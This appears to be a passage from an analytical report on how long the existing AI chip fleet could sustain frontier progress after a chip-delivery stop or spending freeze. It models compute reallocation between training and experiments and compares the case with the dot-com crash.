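It is too early to call the slowdown forecast wrong. The one-to-two-year period runs until September 2027, and the longest lead times, for new chip factories, apply to expansions that nobody has yet completed. New capacity worldwide has also grown more slowly since 2024 than it did during the 2023 surge.

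### After the cushion ends

Once a developer has used up its headroom, its largest training run stops growing. If chip deliveries stopped and OpenAI put all its computing power into training, its largest run would be about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 27 or 28 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI could repeat a run of that size with better methods, but it could not do a larger one without taking chips from someone else.

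OpenAI could make up for lost chips for a while by training longer. Extending a run from six months to 11 would allow 1.8 times as much computing, enough to offset the loss of 45% of the chips. If every chip lasted exactly five years, OpenAI could keep its runs the same size for a little over four years after deliveries stopped. The runs would then shrink quickly, because most of the chips would reach that age within a few months of each other. If only 1% of chips failed each year and owners retired none, the largest six-month run would still be 28 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's after five years.

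OpenAI probably would not use all of its chips for one training run, since that would leave none for customers or experiments. Developers would more likely stop at a run on half of their chips or fewer. Runs would then stop growing earlier and at a smaller size, but they could stay at that size for longer. A developer that had used only half of its chips could lose half of them and still repeat its largest run, though it would have no chips left for anything else.

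During this period, new models would have to improve through better algorithms and data, but researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. Epoch AI warns that slower growth in compute would mean fewer or smaller experiments, making new algorithmic ideas harder to discover. A developer that used most of its research compute on one final run would make this problem worse when it most needed those ideas.

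If spending stayed flat, growth would slow less abruptly. Once OpenAI was using all of its chips for each run, its runs could still grow as fast as its fleet, by about 45% in the fourth year and 42% in the fifth, after losing 5% of its chips a year.

Developers would eventually reach a similar limit without any freeze. Epoch AI expects that once the top developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep their compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

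## How much delay the existing fleet prevents

If chip deliveries stopped, developers could keep enlarging training runs for a year or two, but each larger run would take chips from the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The delay the fleet prevents therefore depends on how much more progress the larger runs add than the lost experiments would have added.

### A model of compute and progress

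The closest published attempt to measure both effects is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

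In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method lets a developer reach the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Efficiency, A, improves with experimental compute, E, according to the paper's equation 2:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Both λ and β are positive constants. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of efficiency proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this growth rate, but every past improvement lowers it, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimentation keeps growing too.

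When experiments grow at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker combine this with the steady past growth of time horizon and compute, and conclude that halving the growth rate of research compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizon.

The conclusion holds only if multiplying training compute by a given factor has the same proportional effect on time horizon at any scale. This was tested on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line across about four orders of magnitude, at a similar slope in both families. The slope was 0.454, so five times the training compute gives about twice the time horizon, a gain that took about seven months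 at the past pace.

This evidence is limited because it covers only two model families, Qwen and Llama. The researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other tests and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The line also levels off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for the amount of training text relative to model size removed part of this effect, but the researchers do not call the result decisive. The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval is 2-fold to 37-fold.

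### The projection, and what it leaves out

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. In their model, AI agents reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend simply continued.

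Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown, so the delay for one-month tasks grows to seven years at 80% reliability. If larger models gain less from extra compute, as the levelling-off suggests, the delays are even longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI has raised its compute target since then, so the slowdown in the forecast may come later or be milder.

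The paper assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research themselves and improve algorithms faster and faster without any more compute. Experimental compute is the only input to Equation 2, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. If hiring continues as before, halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In a crash, hiring would probably slow as well, which would bring the result back towards 50%.

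The forecast also leaves out the cushion. It assumes that training takes a constant share of research compute, so a developer in the model never responds to a slowdown by giving its final run more of the chips it has. Appendix D of the paper drops this assumption, which adds an extra term to the growth of effective compute:

(experiments' share − λ/β × training's share) × (growth rate of training − growth rate of experiments)

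The term is zero if training and experiments grow at the same rate, or if experiments' share is λ/β times training's share. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker consider both conditions plausible and expect the error to be small.

Neither condition would hold at the start of a freeze. If 90% of research compute goes to experiments and 10% to training, and λ/β is 0.95, the first bracket is about 0.8. The second is positive whenever a developer moves compute from experiments to training. Together, the two brackets give the benefit of reallocation. As training's share approaches half, the first bracket falls almost to zero, and moving more compute to training brings no further gain.

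### Five times the training, half the experiments

The proportional rule fails if research compute stops growing, because it would then predict no progress. The rule gives the rate at which progress eventually settles, and progress reaches that rate within months when compute grows as fast as it has. With constant compute, Equation 2 implies that the rate of progress would keep falling without ever reaching zero. The calculations below are original to this report.

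Let efficiency start at 1 and let g be its initial growth rate. If experiments stay constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year:

A^β = 1 + βgt

The growth rate of efficiency after t years is then

g / (1 + βgt)

The paper's estimate of 3.5-fold growth a year corresponds to a g of 1.265. The paper does not give β separately, but it cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Setting both constants to 1 gives a ratio close to that and keeps the arithmetic simple. With those values, efficiency growth would slow from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.7-fold after one year and 1.3-fold after three.

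If a developer with fixed research compute raises the final run's share from 10% to 50%, that run gets five times as much compute. The share left for experiments falls from 90% to 50%, so the developer can run 56% as many, and efficiency initially improves at 56% of its former rate.

| Years after research compute stops growing | Efficiency with 90% on experiments | Efficiency with 50% on experiments | Effective compute with the larger run | Effective compute on the past trend |
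|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 12 | 190 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 16 | 2,600 |

If the developer keeps the old split, its training compute doesn't change, so its effective compute equals the efficiency in the second column. After two years, the larger run has 12 times the original effective compute, compared with 3.5 times under the old split. The fivefold gain in training compute easily outweighs the lost experiments. But both figures are far below the past trend, when training compute and efficiency each grew several-fold every year.

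The slope of 0.454 converts these figures into time horizon, and the seven-month doubling time converts time horizon into months of progress at the past pace. The next table shows how many months of progress a developer would make in two years, compared with 24 on the past trend. It ignores chip failures.

| | Final run's share unchanged | Raised from 10% to 50% | Raised from 2.5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
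| Delivery stop | 6 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| Flat spending | 13 months | 18 months | 24 months |

If chip deliveries stopped, a developer that kept giving 10% of its chips to the training run would fall 18 months behind the trend in two years. Raising that share to 50% would reduce the delay to about 13 months, preventing a little under a third of it.

The last column starts from GPT-6 Astra's training run, which took roughly 90,000 H100e-years, or about 2.5% of what OpenAI's research chips could provide in a year at the projected end-of-2026 level. Using all the research chips for six months would raise that share to 50%, which would multiply training compute by 20 and prevent about two-thirds of the delay. If spending stayed flat, there would be no delay in the first two years. But OpenAI also trains other models, so its final runs together already take more than 2.5%, and the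 true gain is probably between the last two columns.

The choice of β hardly affects the benefit of the larger run. If λ and β are both one-half, a developer whose chip deliveries have stopped would make 7.5 months of progress with the old split and 13.5 months with the larger run, so the gain is still about six months.

Reallocating compute gives a developer a roughly fixed number of months of progress, so it prevents a smaller fraction of the delay as a freeze goes on. After five years without new chips, the trend would have brought 60 months of progress. A developer would have made about 9 months' worth if it kept the old split, and 14 if it put half of its research compute into the training run.

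### Is half too much?

The same equation gives the best split of research compute between training and experiments. In the long run, effective compute is proportional to training compute multiplied by experiment compute to the power λ/β. With λ/β at 0.95, effective compute is highest when training takes 51% of research compute. A developer that gave its final run 90% would have slightly less effective compute after two years than one that gave it 50%. In the long run, it would be no better off than if it had stayed at 10%.

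This result casts some doubt on the model. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, but by this calculation the best share was half. OpenAI knows far more about its own research than outsiders do, and its experiments may be more valuable than they are in the model, though it may also have missed an easy gain. If a tenth was close to the best share, moving much more spending to final runs would help little and could even slow progress.

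The best share would probably be larger in a freeze, for two reasons. First, part of the other nine-tenths went to synthetic data and to training models that OpenAI had not released, and a developer could cut some of that without losing many new ideas. Second, a large run loses its value quickly when much bigger clusters are about to open. If no new chips were coming, its model could stay near the frontier for longer, so it would make sense to give the run more of the chips.

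OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5 small is a reason not to count on the full gain. If OpenAI had put half of its research compute into a bigger model before working out its new post-training methods, it might have ended up with a worse model.

Doing the experiments first would avoid some of that risk. Suppose the developer in the example kept its old split for a year and then moved to half. After two years, it would have 15 times its original effective compute, instead of the 12 times it would have if it had moved at once. But after one year, it would have only 2.3 times, instead of 8.5. A company with strong competitors might not be willing to wait.

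### Progress without faster compute growth

The model starts from steady growth in time horizon, but recent progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth in time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

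The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizon doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. Compute had not begun to grow faster at the same time. The post concludes that capability may depend less on compute than Whitfill and his co-authors thought, because developers can discover methods that raise it with a small fraction of total training compute. If so, a freeze would slow progress less, but the existing fleet would also prevent less delay. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a fivefold increase in training compute is worth under four months of progress instead of seven.

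The post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027, because reinforcement learning had started from a small share of training compute and could not keep expanding so quickly. A discovery on that scale could also happen during a freeze, though fewer experiments would make it less likely. Equation 2 is a smooth curve, so it can't predict when such a discovery would happen. METR staff report that progress has also become harder to track (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

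AI's growing share of research work is a bigger challenge to the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration. However, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) replies that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers got faster, and that counting this expansion cuts AI's share to below half. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, a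 developer that cut experiments from 90% to 50% of its research compute could make up for the loss with about 60% more research labour, which AI might well provide. It would then need still more, because ideas get harder to find. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out, AI's contribution has to keep rising to sustain a faster pace unless compute also grows faster. AI researchers run on chips too, so in a delivery stop they would compete with experiments and training for the same fleet. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the speed-up would survive without new chips.

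Whitfill and eight other economists have since studied this feedback directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes through several simple models of how AI may speed up AI research (described in METR, 2026).

### What a crash would do to progress

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029 if compute growth at the leading developers slows. Chips would still get better, and companies could "research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute." Companies keep buying chips in that scenario, but equation 2 implies a similar result if they stop completely, because efficiency keeps improving even when the amount of experimentation stays constant.

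Companies might also get more chips for the same money if spending stayed flat, because they could put new chips in buildings they already had. At the costs in Epoch AI's 10 GW plan, a company that reused its buildings could buy 1.6 times as many server racks. But it would have to remove old chips to free up power, so the fleet would grow by less than that.

Progress could still slow a great deal without stopping. In the example with constant research compute and an unchanged split, developers would need two years to make the progress that used to take six months. Customers and investors might see little difference between that and a complete stop, especially if they had been paying for the old pace. Epoch AI calls the scaling of compute the key physical trend behind frontier progress.

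On a more pessimistic view, an AI crash would slow AI development much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI developers have relied on growing investment to fund both compute and researchers.

The dot-com crash supports part of this argument. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* quotes Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, who says that telecom companies had laid cable assuming internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Traffic was only doubling each year. Several companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value, but the cable remained. Capacity built for one year of tenfold growth would have lasted more than three years at the actual growth rate.

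Like the spare chips, that spare cable left room for growth. But internet traffic only doubled each year, whereas training runs growing fivefold a year would use up the same tenfold headroom in about 1.4 years. AI developers have also relied on more compute for much of their progress, while internet companies could improve their products without ever more cable. Fibre lasts longer than chips, as Kedrosky argues, but over two or three years the difference in growth rates matters more.

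Share prices can collapse without investment falling nearly as far. The big cloud companies would still earn money from their other businesses, and chips already on order would keep arriving for months. New models trained on those chips might impress investors enough to restart the spending. The existing fleet therefore matters most in a short crash, when a few more months of visible progress could stop weaker investment and slower progress from reinforcing each other. In a long crash, it would only postpone the slowdown.

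Some people expect a crash to help the companies that survive it. Transformer suggests that firms with enough money and conviction could buy compute for "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up their research.

In the example, a developer that doubled its research compute by taking over idle chips at the start of a delivery stop could enlarge both its final run and its experiments. If it kept the same split between them, it would make about 11 months of progress in two years, the same as if it had instead raised the final run's share from 10% to 50%. If it did both, it would make about 17 months of progress.

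To double its research compute, OpenAI would need another 3.5 million H100e, about 8% of the chips projected to be running worldwide. Renting them at $1.50 per H100e-hour would cost $46 billion a year, more than OpenAI's 2026 revenue, so companies with profits from other businesses are more likely to rent that many. The chips would also have to be idle, which is likely only if weak demand caused the spending freeze.

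Harvard economist Shane Greenstein told Transformer that he doubts AI data centres would find other uses after a crash. They are poor at storage and general computing, and many are far from the people who would use them. This could help a surviving AI developer, because fewer other buyers would compete for the chips. A reader of the article objected that distance matters little for chatbots. A signal takes under a tenth of a second to travel from San Francisco to the East Coast and back, while ChatGPT took about half a second to start answering. A developer could therefore serve its users from a remote site and keep its best-connected chips for training.

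But one company's progress can speed up while the industry's slows. Transformer adds that a crash could scare off the larger group of investors who want ordinary returns, which would probably delay advanced AI overall. For a year or two, a survivor that bought its rivals' idle chips could be further ahead than it would otherwise have been. After that, it would need new chips to keep up the pace, and the factories and data centres needed to make and run them might never have been built.
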